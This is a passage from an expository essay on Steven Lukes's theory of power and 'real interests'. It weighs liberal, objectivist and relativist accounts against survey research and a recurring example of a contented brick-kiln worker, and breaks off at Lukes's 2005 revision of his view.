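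Scott argued against two versions of false consciousness. In the "thick" version, subordinates believe in the values that justify their position. In the "thin" version, they merely think their position is natural and inevitable. He replied that subordinates have regularly imagined a world without masters, or one in which they and their masters traded places. Slaves and peasants have also rebelled fairly often and almost always failed, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

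If Scott is right, the liberal view needs only a small change. Researchers should find out what people want when it is safe to say so, and treat public contentment with suspicion. The standard would still be people's own wants, and theorists would not have to work out what people would want under other conditions.

Lukes accepts much of Scott's evidence but thinks it comes from the cases most favourable to Scott's view. Most of it concerns open brutality, and Scott believed that coercion makes people less likely to comply willingly, because they can see why they are complying. Milder and less visible kinds of domination might work differently. Scott also admitted some exceptions. Subordinates may come to accept an arrangement if they have a prospect of rising within it, or if they live somewhere like a thought-reform camp, where they have no chance to talk freely. He also conceded that John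 Gaventa's study of Appalachian miners supported both versions of false consciousness.

Lukes's more serious complaint concerns cases with no hidden transcript to consult. Scott's policy was to interpret compliance as tactical unless there was reason to think otherwise. This has the same fault that Polsby found in theories of false consciousness. It treats both a peasant's complaints about his landlord and his praise for him as resistance, which makes it hard to disprove. Scott considered the possibility that people who pretend to accept their position for long enough come to accept it sincerely, but he treated this as a rival to his own account. Lukes asks why both could not be true, even of the same person.

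### The women's groups in Andhra Pradesh

Nussbaum's report on the women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped valuing deference, combines these explanations. In a passage that Lukes quotes, she describes a woman who has no legal right to property or divorce, has had no formal education, and will very likely be beaten if she looks for a job. If such a woman says she endorses modesty and self-abnegation, Nussbaum doubts that her statement should be "the last word on the matter".

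A liberal can respond that he would have followed the women's wants both before and after they joined, supporting deference while they valued it and opposing it once they did not. This is consistent, but it doesn't address the possibility that the women might now say the old arrangement was bad for them all along. He would then have to either accept that judgement because it is theirs, and so admit that their earlier statements were wrong about their interests at the time, or overrule what they say now.

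The report does not show why the women used to defer. The groups may have changed what they wanted, or, as Scott would expect, the women may have resented deferring for years and found in the groups a safe place to say so. The speed of the change fits either explanation. The women who joined may also have been the ones who already had doubts. Private interviews with members before they joined, and with neighbours who never did, would help distinguish these possibilities.

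### Do the disadvantaged defend the system more?

Psychologists have tested a related claim on far larger numbers of people. In 1994 John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed **system justification theory**, which holds that people have a motive to see existing social arrangements as fair, even when those arrangements harm them. In 2003 Jost and three colleagues examined the prediction that the people a system harms most might defend it most. The reasoning is that a poor person who goes along with a system that keeps her poor may feel uncomfortable about helping to maintain it, and she can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the system is fair.

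Jost and his colleagues reported support for this from four American national surveys. Low-income respondents were more likely than others to accept limits on citizens' and the media's right to criticise the government. Low-income Latinos were more likely than richer Latinos to trust government officials. More than 80 per cent of the poorest respondents agreed that large differences in income are necessary to get people to work hard.

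Larger studies have mostly found the opposite. In *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, Brandt (2013) analysed data on 151,794 people from two long-running American survey programmes and the World Values Survey. The average effect was usually close to zero or the reverse of the prediction, with low-status people seeing the system as less legitimate. The entry *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* in FORRT's online database of replications lists Brandt's study as a failed replication of the 2003 result.

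Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, then collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ladder from 1 to 10 according to their money, education and job. They also said whether society was fair, whether they trusted the government and institutions, and whether status differences were legitimate. People at the top of the ladder rated the system as more legitimate than people at the bottom did, by about 15 per cent of the scale. The researchers examined eight further variables, including self-esteem and civil liberties, and none reversed the pattern.

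These participants were mostly university students, and their average position on the ladder was 6, so few of them resembled the kiln worker. The ladder is also an awkward measure because a woman who has never noticed that she is disadvantaged will not put herself on the bottom rung. *The Role of Income in System Justification*, an article on the same question, points out that people often misjudge their status and tend to place themselves in the middle.

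The choice of measure can change the answer. *Revisiting the status-legitimacy hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in Brandt's 2013 data, people with less education defended the system more, while people who put themselves in a lower social class defended it less. The review also describes a study from New Zealand in which disadvantaged ethnic groups supported the policies behind their own disadvantage more than the advantaged group did, but did not think the political system as a whole any fairer. Another researcher looked for a similar pattern with income and found that poorer people were more dissatisfied with the income gap. Other work found that people who felt powerless were more inclined to see authorities and hierarchy as legitimate. Feeling powerless is closer to what Lukes had in mind than having a low income, so this finding deserves more attention than a simple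 count of studies for and against would give it.

Agreeing with a society's ideals is also different from approving of how it works. A poor man who says that hard work should bring success may be criticising his country for falling short of that ideal. Zimmerman and Reyna (2013), in *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance*, found that people of every status endorsed such ideals more to promote an ideal system than to defend the actual one. Low-status people were more likely to notice the gap between the two and were less satisfied with the American system.

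Some evidence suggests that people absorb a low opinion of their own group without expressing it. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups* drew on 715,721 online participants from 14 nations. People from disadvantaged groups tended to favour other groups on Implicit Association Tests, which measure how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. But these associations don't show what people want, let alone that they want to remain in a disadvantaged position.

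Research results are still mixed. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis*, found that greater inequality sometimes narrows the gap between status groups in how much they defend the system. *Social position and economic system justification in Canada* suggests that some findings conflict because disadvantaged people generally come to doubt a system that fails them, but may accept it where rejecting it would be too burdensome. Scott expected the opposite, since he thought heavy pressure prevents sincere acceptance.

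The surveys mostly support the liberal view. People near the bottom tend to be less satisfied than people near the top, so what they say is some evidence of how they are doing. The strong prediction, that the worst-off are generally the system's strongest defenders, looks false. Yang and colleagues report that Jost denies his theory ever implied this and claims only that disadvantaged people defend the system to some extent.

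Lukes doesn't need the strong prediction either. He compares what dominated people want with what they would want if they were free of the power over them, whereas the surveys compare dominated people with people who are better off. Suppose kiln owners rate their society's fairness at 8 out of 10 and the workers rate it at 5. The workers are less satisfied, as Brandt would expect. But their rating might have been 2 if the owners had not spent years telling them that the work was natural for women. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the owners' message raised the workers' rating.

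### What the liberal view can concede

A liberal can accept a good deal of this without giving up his standard. He can count wants that people reveal only in private. He can also condemn threats without questioning anyone's wants. Lukes notes that someone who thinks of freedom simply as doing what one prefers can still regard outside coercion as domination. If a husband would beat his wife for taking a job, a liberal can object to the threat without knowing whether she wants a job.

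He can also correct mistakes about facts. McCoy points out that people may be wrong about how to achieve their own long-term aims. Suppose the kiln worker carries bricks to keep her daughters in school, and believes that no kiln pays women more. If one in the next village does, telling her so helps her get what she already wants. This is true whether her employer lied to her or she had never heard of the place.

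In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought an officer could seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger were uncertain, Mill thought the officer should warn him and let him decide. An officer who seizes the man is guessing what he would want if he knew about the bridge. This stays close to the liberal view because the guess concerns a single fact and the man can confirm or reject it a moment later.

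An analyst departs from the liberal view when he stops treating the person's answer as final. He is using a test like Connolly's if he says she would answer differently after living both kinds of life, and Lukes's test if he sets her answer aside because her employer's power shaped it.

The kiln worker's belief that skilled jobs are naturally for men is close to this boundary. It is partly a factual belief about what women can do, and a liberal could correct it by taking her to a kiln where women do the skilled work. But it may also be a judgement about what is proper for women. If she watches them work and still says that such jobs are not for her, the liberal has to accept her answer, even if he suspects she learned it from years at her own kiln.

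## The objectivist view: some interests do not depend on wants

An objectivist can reject the kiln worker's answer. On this view, some things are good or bad for her whatever she wants, so an observer may ask what carrying bricks does to her spine before asking how she feels about it. Lukes calls such interests objective in *Power, Freedom and Reason*, a chapter of the 2005 book. An objectivist would also say that a boilermaker's deafness is bad for him, even if he is proud of it because it marks him as an old hand.

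This makes part of the analyst's work easier. The analyst can ask whether the worker's spine would be healthy if the owner had bought carts, rather than what she would choose if he had no power over her. A doctor who has examined women at a kiln with carts may be able to answer that. The question is still counterfactual, but it concerns her body rather than her hypothetical wants.

Sen used the survey of Bengali widows to argue against utilitarians, who judge arrangements by the satisfaction they produce. If people bear hunger quietly, a utilitarian counts less dissatisfaction.

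Objectivists disagree about where such interests come from. Marxists derive them from a person's place in the economy, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg from what almost any plan of life requires, and Sen and Nussbaum from the opportunities people should have.

### Interests from class position

Lukács (1920), in *Class Consciousness*, started from Marx's remark that the question was what the working class is and what it will have to do, not what goal this or that worker, or even all workers, had in mind. Lukács thought that any society contains a limited number of typical positions in production. For each position, he thought, a theorist can infer what people would think and feel if they could assess their situation, the interests arising from it, and its connection with the whole of society.

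This resembles Connolly's test, since both appeal to what people would think if they were better informed. But for Connolly the informed choice determines a person's interests, whereas for Lukács the interests already arise from the worker's situation and the informed worker merely recognises them.

The approach is attractive because it can explain why people in a given position make a particular mistake. Lukács took an example from Marx's theory of wages. Suppose a worker produces the value of her day's wage in six hours and works for ten. On Marx's theory she works the other four hours for nothing, but because she receives a wage for the day, all ten look paid. A slave's work looks entirely unpaid, even the part that covers his keep. Nobody has to lie to the wage worker for her to get this wrong, and Lukács thought such beliefs were in one sense justified by the situation of the people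 who held them. He also thought employers had false beliefs. They could not accept a correct theory of economic crises, because that would mean looking at society from another class's standpoint. This makes his theory less insulting to workers than Hay's complaint about dupes suggests.

The weakest step is inferring the worker's interests from her position in production. Even if she does work four hours unpaid, she might be better off with higher wages, a plot of land or the abolition of wage labour, and her position does not show which. The sociologist Theodor Geiger said of Marx's "true interests" that at this point analysis ends and "religious mania alone speaks". Ralf Dahrendorf, another sociologist, offered a less partisan version, in which opposed interests belong to positions of authority and subordination. Lukes objected that Dahrendorf assumed what a researcher ought to find out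 from evidence.

Some Marxists argued that workers have no class bias because they own nothing and so have no special interest to protect. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* calls this "sheer sophistry". People who own nothing may have a special interest in destroying the property system that deprives them, and things other than owning property can also distort a person's judgement.

Lukács's method may be better suited to explaining behaviour. *Reification of Consciousness* notes that he saw a similarity between his theory and the sociologist Max Weber's ideal types, which are simplified models of how people act in a given situation. A model of the small shopkeeper might explain why shopkeepers vote against cooperative stores without showing that voting this way is good for them.

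The political theorist Jeffrey Isaac also started from class position in *Power and Marxist Theory* (1987), but took a different route. He drew on realist philosophers of science, who explain what a thing can do by its structure, as the structure of copper explains why it conducts electricity. Isaac similarly explained an employer's power by a lasting relationship in which one side owns the workplace and the other has to sell its labour. On this account, the employer has power even when both sides do only what they ordinarily do, so an analyst need not show that the workers would have behaved differently without it.

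Isaac's account fits the kiln well, because the owner has power over the worker before any dispute begins. It is less helpful for identifying her interests. While she depends on a wage, she has a reason to keep her job, but the structure of the kiln does not show what sort of life would be good for her. Her position there also depends on more than class. As a wage worker, she shares the men's interest in higher pay, but the men may gain from keeping the skilled jobs for themselves.

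### What almost any plan of life requires

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg defines an interest as a stake, which a person has in something if he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Feinberg calls some interests ulterior. These are long-range aims, such as raising a family or writing a book. A person has an interest in such an aim only because he wants to achieve it, and the interest ends if he stops wanting to. Even a strong want may not be enough to create an interest. A football fan who has no money on the match may long for his team to win, but if it loses, he suffers only disappointment.

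Welfare interests are interests in things that people need for almost any aim, such as health and enough money. Feinberg thinks that some of these things, including health, are good even for people who do not want them. The case for this version is that people can accept it without agreeing about how to live, since a priest and a professional gambler, for example, both need working lungs.

Feinberg refuses to go further and say that being an excellent person is in everyone's interest. He imagines a cold, greedy and vulgar man who is doing very well. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus thought that having such a character was punishment enough. Feinberg suggests that we find this convincing because we already want to be good, so we would lose something by becoming like the man. The man himself has no such want and loses nothing. It would be good if he improved, but that does not make it good *for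 him*.

This modesty is awkward for a theory of power. Feinberg accepts that morally corrupting a young child does him no direct harm if he can still pursue his interests effectively. By the same reasoning, if parents teach their daughter to be meek, and she grows up healthy, financially secure and happy to be meek, they have not harmed her unless her meekness gets in the way of something she comes to want. Yet Mill condemned this kind of upbringing, and Lukes had it in mind when he wrote about power shaping people's wants. By Feinberg's standard, the kiln harms women if the work ruins their backs or pays them too little to live on. If it does neither, they are not harmed by having learned to expect nothing better.

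Feinberg's weakest step is to say that health is good even for those who do not want it. He defines welfare interests as means to whatever else people aim at, but a man who intends to drink himself to death has little use for a healthy liver. If health matters only as a means, it is hard to see why it matters to him. If it matters to him anyway, Feinberg has admitted one good that does not depend on a person's aims, and someone may ask why there should not be others. He could answer that nearly everyone needs health, which is enough to justify clean water for a city but does not settle what is good for the unusual person who has no use for health.

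### Opportunities people may decline

Sen and Nussbaum judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Sen's standard illustration compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but the person fasting could eat. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and some control over one's surroundings. Sen preferred to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

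This version covers more of what happens at the kiln. The owner's refusal to train women takes an opportunity away from the worker even if she would never have used it, and even if no other woman there wants a skilled job. This version is also less intrusive than a list of things people must do. If an official opens the training course to women, they gain the capability, and those who prefer to carry bricks can go on doing so. Lukes accepts that theorists may understand real interests as central capabilities that existing arrangements rule out.

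But the list needs a defense. Nussbaum admits that it includes many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves, and some that many women do not pursue even today. She knows that it goes against deep and widespread preferences in traditions of male power, and she argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She may well be right, but to know which preferences to set aside, she needs either a reason to think that power has distorted them or an independent reason to value what is on the list. If she relies on distortion, she faces Lukes's problem of showing what people would have wanted without it.

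Nussbaum has some evidence from people who have lived in the conditions she criticises. She holds that the seclusion of women in parts of northern India, where they "just peep out of their houses", is incompatible with fully human functioning. She quotes an illiterate old woman who had recently travelled to Delhi with a group and said that secluded women were more like "sheep and buffaloes" than women. The woman spoke as an insider and had seen something of both ways of life, so she came close to meeting Connolly's condition. But her neighbours who stayed at home might have disagreed, and her opinion cannot show that the same trip would have changed their minds.

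### The believer who refuses treatment

Lukes's example of believers who refuse life-saving treatment, which came from the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, shows how these versions differ. Suppose one believer is a woman who will die without an operation.

Lukács's method gives almost no guidance here. A Marxist might explain the woman's faith by her place in society, but factory workers and factory owners can both hold that faith, and both would die of the same disease. To say that her real interest is to live, the Marxist would need a standard from outside Lukács's method.

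On Feinberg's account, she has a welfare interest in staying alive, because she needs to be alive to pursue almost any earthly aim. But her most important aim is salvation, and she believes the operation would destroy her chance of it. Feinberg defines a person's overall self-interest as the harmonious advancement of all her interests, and hers cannot all advance together. He also holds that a want creates an ulterior interest only if the person can reasonably hope to fulfil it and can influence the result. Her pastor and an atheist would disagree about whether she can reasonably hope for heaven. So a political scientist who wants to know whether she has an interest in salvation may first have to decide whether her religion is true.

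Even if we were sure that refusing surgery is bad for a patient, that would not entitle a surgeon to operate on her. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg believed in personal sovereignty. On this view, a person who rashly endangers his own life must be the one to decide what to do with it, at least where the choice does not directly involve others' interests, because "it belongs to him and to no one else".

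The capabilities version gives the most satisfactory answer. If the hospital has offered the operation and the woman is free to accept it, she has the opportunity and has declined it, much as a person fasting declines food. If her husband would throw her out for accepting, she lacks a real opportunity, and he has done something wrong whatever she believes. But refusing the operation, unlike fasting, ends all her other opportunities. A list of capabilities does not show whether protecting her freedom to refuse matters more than preserving those opportunities.

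None of these answers shows whether her pastor has dominated her. He has taught her something that will lead to her death, so he has affected her welfare interest in living. But if she has considered his teaching carefully and would hold to it anywhere, many people would call this faith rather than domination. To decide which it is, an analyst has to look at how she came to believe it, and a list of human needs helps little with that.

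### Khader's attempt to keep people's judgement in view

An objective standard can also be insulting, if its users assume that anyone who accepts less cannot think for herself. The philosopher Serene Khader tried to avoid this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she thinks adaptive preferences are a problem because they fail to lead to flourishing lives, not because the people who have them lack autonomy. She treats oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices among the few options they have. She also objects to blaming their cultures for these limits, and disagrees with Nussbaum and another feminist philosopher, Susan Okin, who she thinks portray women as mere victims of backward cultures.

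Khader calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because outsiders rely on an idea of what a good life includes to decide when to start asking questions. It is deliberative because they then work out with the people concerned whether anything is wrong and what to do about it.

Suppose an aid worker meets a malnourished woman who eats only after her husband and sons have finished. Her malnutrition is a good reason to ask why she eats last. She may explain that the family lives on her husband's wages and he cannot work hungry, or that he hits her if she eats first. A lecture on self-respect would be useless in either case. In the first case the family may need more food, and in the second she may need somewhere safe to go.

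This improves on both leaving her alone and overruling her. It also lets a theorist say that an arrangement is bad for a woman without calling her deluded. But it moves attention away from the kind of power that interested Lukes most. If she eats last because she has weighed her options sensibly, her husband may control her behaviour without having shaped what she wants.

Critics of such accounts object that a list of what people need to flourish reflects the ideals of the culture that produced it. An aid agency may assume that a woman should have her own income, while the women in a village may put more value on a household that shares everything. Khader responds by keeping her idea of flourishing minimal and rather vague, and by having people from different cultures work it out together. This would help catch an agency's mistakes, but the agency usually provides the money, and villagers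 who want the money may say what they think the agency wants to hear.

Critics who raise this objection can also exaggerate how foreign these ideals are. Nussbaum begins her book with lines from "Letter from a Wife", a 1914 story by the Bengali writer Rabindranath Tagore. After fifteen years in her husband's family, known only as the second daughter-in-law, the wife realises that she is something more. The idea that a woman is more than her place in a household evidently had Indian defenders, though that does not prove it right.

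### How much a short list can decide

A short list of basic needs is most useful when people's contentment hides physical damage. By this standard, for instance, the kiln worker has a claim to a safer job even before she asks for one.

An injury to someone's basic needs does not by itself show that anyone has power over him. Feinberg points out that earthquakes and plagues can also harm people, though only human beings can invade their interests. People can also damage someone's health with his full consent. If a promoter pays a boxer to fight for a title and the fight contributes to brain damage, the promoter exercises power over him by Lukes's 1974 definition, provided that health counts as an interest whatever the boxer prefers. But if the boxer knows the risk, has other ways to earn a living and wants the title more than anything else, it seems wrong to call this domination. To distinguish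 him from a boxer who fights because he owes the promoter money, an analyst has to ask how free each man's choice was.

Even a very short list of needs can contain conflicts. Clean air and a steady wage are both basic needs, and the steelworkers of Gary may have had to choose between them. Adding up needs does not show how much risk to his lungs a father should accept to feed his children. Feinberg also allows that a parent's own interests can include a child's well-being, so if the kiln worker ruins her back to keep her daughters in school, she damages one of her interests and advances another.

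Theorists of power mostly disagree about people whose basic needs are not obviously at stake. A well-fed wife may believe she ought to obey her husband, and a healthy low-caste family may believe it deserves its rank. A list of only food, health and safety gives no reason to say that these beliefs are against these people's interests. Nussbaum's longer list does, but only because it includes items like practical reason and control over one's surroundings, which people who value obedience or inherited rank may reject or interpret differently.

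The kiln worker's case divides in the same way. A doctor can testify that carrying bricks is bad for her back. But if the owner buys carts and pays her a decent wage while still refusing to train women, the doctor has nothing more to add, and the worker and her critics can still disagree about whether the rule harms her.

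## The relativist view: no standard is independent of an outlook

A relativist thinks no further fact could settle whether the rule against training women harms the contented kiln worker. On this view, the worker and her critics each judge the rule from an outlook, a set of values about how people should live, and nobody can determine which outlook is correct without relying on one.

People reach this view by different arguments, often without distinguishing them. One is that people will never stop disputing what "power" and "interests" mean. Another is that cultures have different ideas of a good life and there is no neutral way to choose between them. A third, drawn from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, is that power forms the people whose free choice Lukes wanted to consult. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Two people from the same culture may argue about the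 meaning of "interests" all their lives, and Foucault's argument would threaten Lukes's test even if every culture had the same values.

### Words that people never stop disputing

When Gallie introduced essentially contested concepts in 1956, he imagined a championship with no official judges. Each team has its own style of play, its supporters insist that its style is best, and no result ends the argument. He thought that words like "democracy" and "art" worked similarly, and Lukes thought the same of "power".

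Yet Lukes also thought his own view was better than its rivals. In 1974 he called Parsons's and Arendt's definitions "rationally defensible" but "of less value" than his. He objected that they leave out power over people, and he argued that his terms could express everything Parsons and Arendt wanted to say, and more clearly. By 2005 Lukes acknowledged that critics found his claims incompatible.

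Both claims can be true, because one side may have the better arguments in a dispute that never ends. Gallie thought that an argument could give a supporter good reason to change sides, even if it left the other supporters unmoved. So contestability does not imply relativism. But Lukes's two reasons, though good reasons to keep "power over" in the vocabulary, don't show what he needed to show, that the radical conception of interests is better than the liberal one. An analyst who finds power where his colleagues find none may have noticed something they missed, or he may be wrong.

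The political philosopher John Gray argued in 1977 that a strong version of the contestability thesis leads to a scepticism that is probably self-defeating. If there are always good reasons to reject any use of the word "power", then there are good reasons to reject Lukes's use too, and he can't expect the kiln owner to take his accusation seriously. Lukes needs only the weaker claim that such disputes depend on values and tend to last. He had noticed a related difficulty in *Relativism* (1974), a pair of papers in which he debated the sociologist W. G. Runciman. People who disagree about a concept must share some core of meaning, or they are not disagreeing about the same thing.

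A 1979 exchange was about how much that core contains. Bloch, Heading and Lawrence (1979), in *Power in Social Theory*, argued for a "non-relative view" of power. Lukes replied that identifying cases of power is "always theory-relative in a deep and complex way". *Must Radicals be Marxists?* accepts his reply but limits it by holding that any theory of power has to cover certain central cases, such as a master's power over a slave.

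This rules out some bad theories, but fewer than one might hope. Even Arendt explained slavery, by the organised solidarity of the masters. The central cases are also easy to agree on. Lukes says nobody now seriously doubts that slavery, serfdom and apartheid are forms of domination, partly because they are openly coercive. People who agree that slavery is domination may still disagree about whether the contented kiln worker, whom nobody is threatening, is dominated.

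Haugaard (2010), in *Power: a 'family resemblance' concept*, thinks that Lukes should have gone further and accepted a plural view, in which "power" is like the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's "game", a word for many things that overlap without all sharing any single feature. Power to do things, power over people, empowerment and domination all belong to the family. Haugaard denies that relativism follows. The plural view is a sensible way to settle the dispute between Lukes and Arendt, who were mostly describing different things, but it can't settle the one at the kiln, where the liberal and the radical disagree about the same thing, domination.

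### Whether one culture can judge another

In *Relativism*, Lukes rejected relativism about facts, arguing that we could not translate a foreign people's beliefs unless they shared some basic logic with us and lived in the same world. He found no similar argument against moral relativism. A community might base its moral reasoning on divine commands, the authority of elders or the fear of shame, and he could think of no principle of moral reasoning that every such system had to accept. He concluded that "there is no Archimedean point" in morality, meaning no place outside all moralities from which to judge them.

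He distinguished the observation that moralities conflict from the philosophical thesis that reason cannot settle the deepest conflicts, and held that neither implies that we ought to judge each society by its own values. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that people who say it is wrong to condemn another society's values often also say that "wrong" only ever means "wrong for a given society", and so contradict themselves. A relativist who tells the labour inspector to leave the kiln alone out of respect for local custom is making a moral judgement, and has to defend it like any other.

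Lukes's discussion of a survey by Runciman shows how he distinguished facts from morals. Runciman asked British people what sort of people were doing noticeably better than they were. Few manual workers mentioned anyone in a non-manual job, although many non-manual workers earned far more than even the most prosperous manual workers. If the manual workers did not know this, they were mistaken about their society, and Lukes was willing to call that false consciousness. But he noted that the survey was too crude to show whether they didn't know or didn't think the comparison mattered to them.

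Runciman then used Rawls's theory of justice to work out which inequalities the workers ought to resent, and counted a failure to resent them as false consciousness too. Lukes objected that this showed only how the workers' feelings looked to someone with a particular morality. Rawls had asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Lukes thought it was impossible to imagine people without any history or social position, and that Rawls had unknowingly imagined rather cautious modern Western liberals instead.

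Lukes published this criticism in the same year as his own test, which also depends on an imagined choice. His test is more modest, since it removes only the employer's power, but one can still ask why the choice she makes without that power should count for more than the one she makes under it. An obvious answer is that independence is valuable, but not everybody agrees. The sociologist Richard Sennett argues that liberals treat dependence on others as shameful, and that this attitude is particular to a culture. Lukes reports Sennett's view that there can be dignity in dependence, in public as well as private life.

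Relativists charge radical theories of power with ethnocentrism. The worker may be proud of her loyalty to the family that owns the kiln, and an observer who treats her pride as a symptom of domination may only be expressing what people in his own country dislike.

Some kinds of evidence would help answer the charge. The observer should first check that he has understood the worker. Runciman's half of *Relativism* warns that people may not believe what they appear to assert. Many English people in church say or sing things that sound like statements of fact without regarding them as true or false. When the worker says that skilled jobs are "natural" for men, she may be repeating a polite formula. Her words may also have no exact equivalent in the observer's language, even if they agree about what counts as evidence.

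He can then test the factual beliefs on which the local morality relies, and look for cases where people don't follow their own principles. As Lukes pointed out, this criticism needs no outside moral standard. If the owner says he excludes women because they ruin the bricks, someone can check whether they do.

Some critics also come from within the culture. Low-caste converts sought equality, and members of the women's groups in Andhra Pradesh came to reject deference, so these values are not simply foreign imports. This is probably the best reply to the charge, because those who make it tend to write as though each culture had a single outlook, usually that of its most powerful members. But it shows only that the standard has local supporters. It also has local opponents, and the number of people on each side doesn't determine which side is right.

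A society that did without the value altogether would be harder to answer. Lukes thought he had found something close to this in *The Mountain People*, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's book about the Ik, a starving people in Uganda. Turnbull reported that they had abandoned family, cooperation, love and hope because these made survival harder. Lukes took the Ik as evidence that a society of sorts can live by almost any code. Turnbull's account is poor evidence of a rival morality, since people who stop sharing food in a famine need not think selfishness is good.

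### Whether power forms the person who chooses

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault discussed the Panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching and would therefore have to watch themselves. Foucault thought that schools, factories and hospitals used similar methods. On his account, power not only forbids things but also produces people with particular habits, skills, desires and ideas of what is normal. The philosopher Sandra Bartky applied this to the woman who checks her make-up half a dozen times a day. Nobody forces her to, and Bartky compares her to an inmate who has become her own guard.

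In *Discourses of Power* (1996), the political theorist Barry Hindess drew out the consequences for theories like Lukes's. In the kiln example, Lukes would ask what the worker would choose if the owner had no power over her. But her tastes, confidence and ways of reasoning come from her family, her religion and the people who trained her, and Foucault counts such training as power. Removing only the owner's power would leave these influences in place, and removing them too would leave nobody to choose. On this argument, she can make no choice that is independent of power. Hindess concluded that even the ideal of a rational, autonomous person is one of domination's "most fundamental effects". If so, it makes no sense to hope for a society free of power's harmful effects, or to suppose that power could rest on rational consent.

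The premise that other people form us is true, and Lukes never denied it. The argument also depends on the premise that forming someone means dominating her, which is much less plausible. The philosopher Charles Taylor made this objection to Foucault in 1984. We generally come to like the foods that people gave us as children, but it would be odd to say that our culture dominates us by feeding us. Taylor thought that domination has to be an imposition that goes against a person's desires, purposes or interests. If every influence counted as domination, the word would no longer distinguish domination from any other influence. Lukes accepts this objection and relies on it.

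Taylor defends the use of the word "domination", but he doesn't show whether it applies at the kiln. The rule against training women doesn't conflict with any of the contented worker's present desires. If it is an imposition on her, it must conflict with some purpose or interest that she doesn't recognise. Her critics and the relativist disagree about whether it does.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser raised a different problem in 1981. Foucault plainly wanted his readers to object to what he described, but he gave them no reason to think that resisting is better than submitting. He would have needed a moral standard to do so, and his theory cast doubt on such standards. Hindess's conclusion has a similar weakness. If nobody could ever be free of domination, saying that domination produced autonomy is hardly a criticism of autonomy.

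Lukes adds that Foucault mostly described designs for controlling people, such as Bentham's drawings for a prison, and did not investigate how well they worked in practice. In his last years, Foucault changed his position. He held that power is exercised "only over free subjects", and kept the word "domination" for relations so lopsided and rigid that they leave people very little liberty. Lukes thinks this leaves the original theory with only the familiar point that people grow up into roles their society offers them, and sometimes reject those roles. That seems right, but the old problem returns, because someone has to decide how little liberty counts as domination.

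Foucault's claim that each society has its own "regime of truth" is more damaging, because it would prevent us from correcting even factual mistakes. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg came close to this view in his study of the Danish town of Aalborg, writing that power "determines what counts as knowledge". But he also showed how an award-winning plan to improve the town centre ended in environmental damage, while well-placed people used surveys and technical arguments to manufacture agreement. He could show this only by comparing what they said with what happened.

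The political scientist Clarissa Hayward put Foucault's ideas to a harder test by observing two schools in Connecticut. North End, in a poor and largely black city neighbourhood, stressed obedience and punished pupils for breaking even trivial rules. Fair View, in a rich white suburb, let children help make the rules and argue with their teachers. Hayward claimed that power constrained both groups equally, because Fair View had its own norms of character and learning and punished breaches of them at least as severely. Lukes admired her observations but replied that a norm can also make people freer. Children whose teachers expect them to question rules can do something the North End children can't. Lukes was also interested in Hayward's observation that people rarely question a norm they experience as their own free choice.

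Hayward (2006), in *On Power and Responsibility*, offers a standard that does not mention real interests. She judges power relations by how far they enable the people affected to help shape and reshape them. At the kiln, a researcher would ask whether the worker has any say over the rule against training women. This is much easier to find out than what the worker would want in other circumstances. But Hayward's standard won't satisfy a relativist, because it assumes people ought to have a say, and the worker may think such decisions belong to the owner.

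### Describing power without judging it

Colin Hay, who complained that Lukes treats people as dupes, proposed in 1997 to separate the analysis of power from moral criticism of it. On his definition, people exercise power when they change others' behaviour directly, and also when they shape the context in which others act and so change what is possible for them. The kiln owner narrows what the worker can do by refusing to train women, so he exercises power over her, whatever she wants and whether or not the refusal harms her. Anyone who thinks the rule is wrong can say so, but as a separate judgement of their own.

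This removes much of the confusion in Lukes's 1974 definition, and Lukes moved in the same direction when he corrected that definition in 2005.

But he did not think anyone could describe power without making value judgements. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) examined a narrow definition, based on rational choice theory, that was supposed to be purely analytic. They argued that it was as morally loaded as any other, and that using it closed off political questions by making them look technical. Hay faces a similar difficulty, though he was not their target. The owner shapes the worker's surroundings in countless ways, from deciding whether to train women to choosing what colour to paint the gate. A researcher who writes about the training and ignores the gate has already judged which effects matter.

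Comparing how much power people have raises the same problem. Lukes observes that most people would say a judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who can't, even if the second judge can choose from a wider range of lesser sentences. They say so because death matters more to the defendant. People of nearly every outlook agree about death, so a researcher can often make such comparisons without much controversy. It is harder to say whether an employer who controls women's training has more power than a priest who controls their marriages.

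Hay's proposal therefore mostly shifts the need for real interests from describing power to criticizing it. A researcher can report what the owner did, and how it limited the worker's options, without deciding what is good for her. A critic can also object that the rule is unfair, or that the women had no say in it, without making that judgment. But to say that the rule is bad *for her*, although she is content with it, the critic still needs a standard of what is good for her. Hay's approach at least requires the critic to state that standard openly, and the owner can dispute it without denying what happened at the kiln.

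## Lukes's 2005 view: domination as a loss of autonomy

In 2005 Lukes partly agreed with Hay. His 1974 definition had built the moral judgement into the word "power". He now moved that judgement to the narrower word "domination" and gave a new account of what domination damages.

Lukes now accepted that power may go unused or may serve the people subject to it, and that those people have several interests, which may conflict. He also criticised his old habit of describing every case as a relation between one A and one B. The kiln worker's husband, her priest and the men in the skilled jobs may all have some power over her, and the owner may be in debt to a moneylender.

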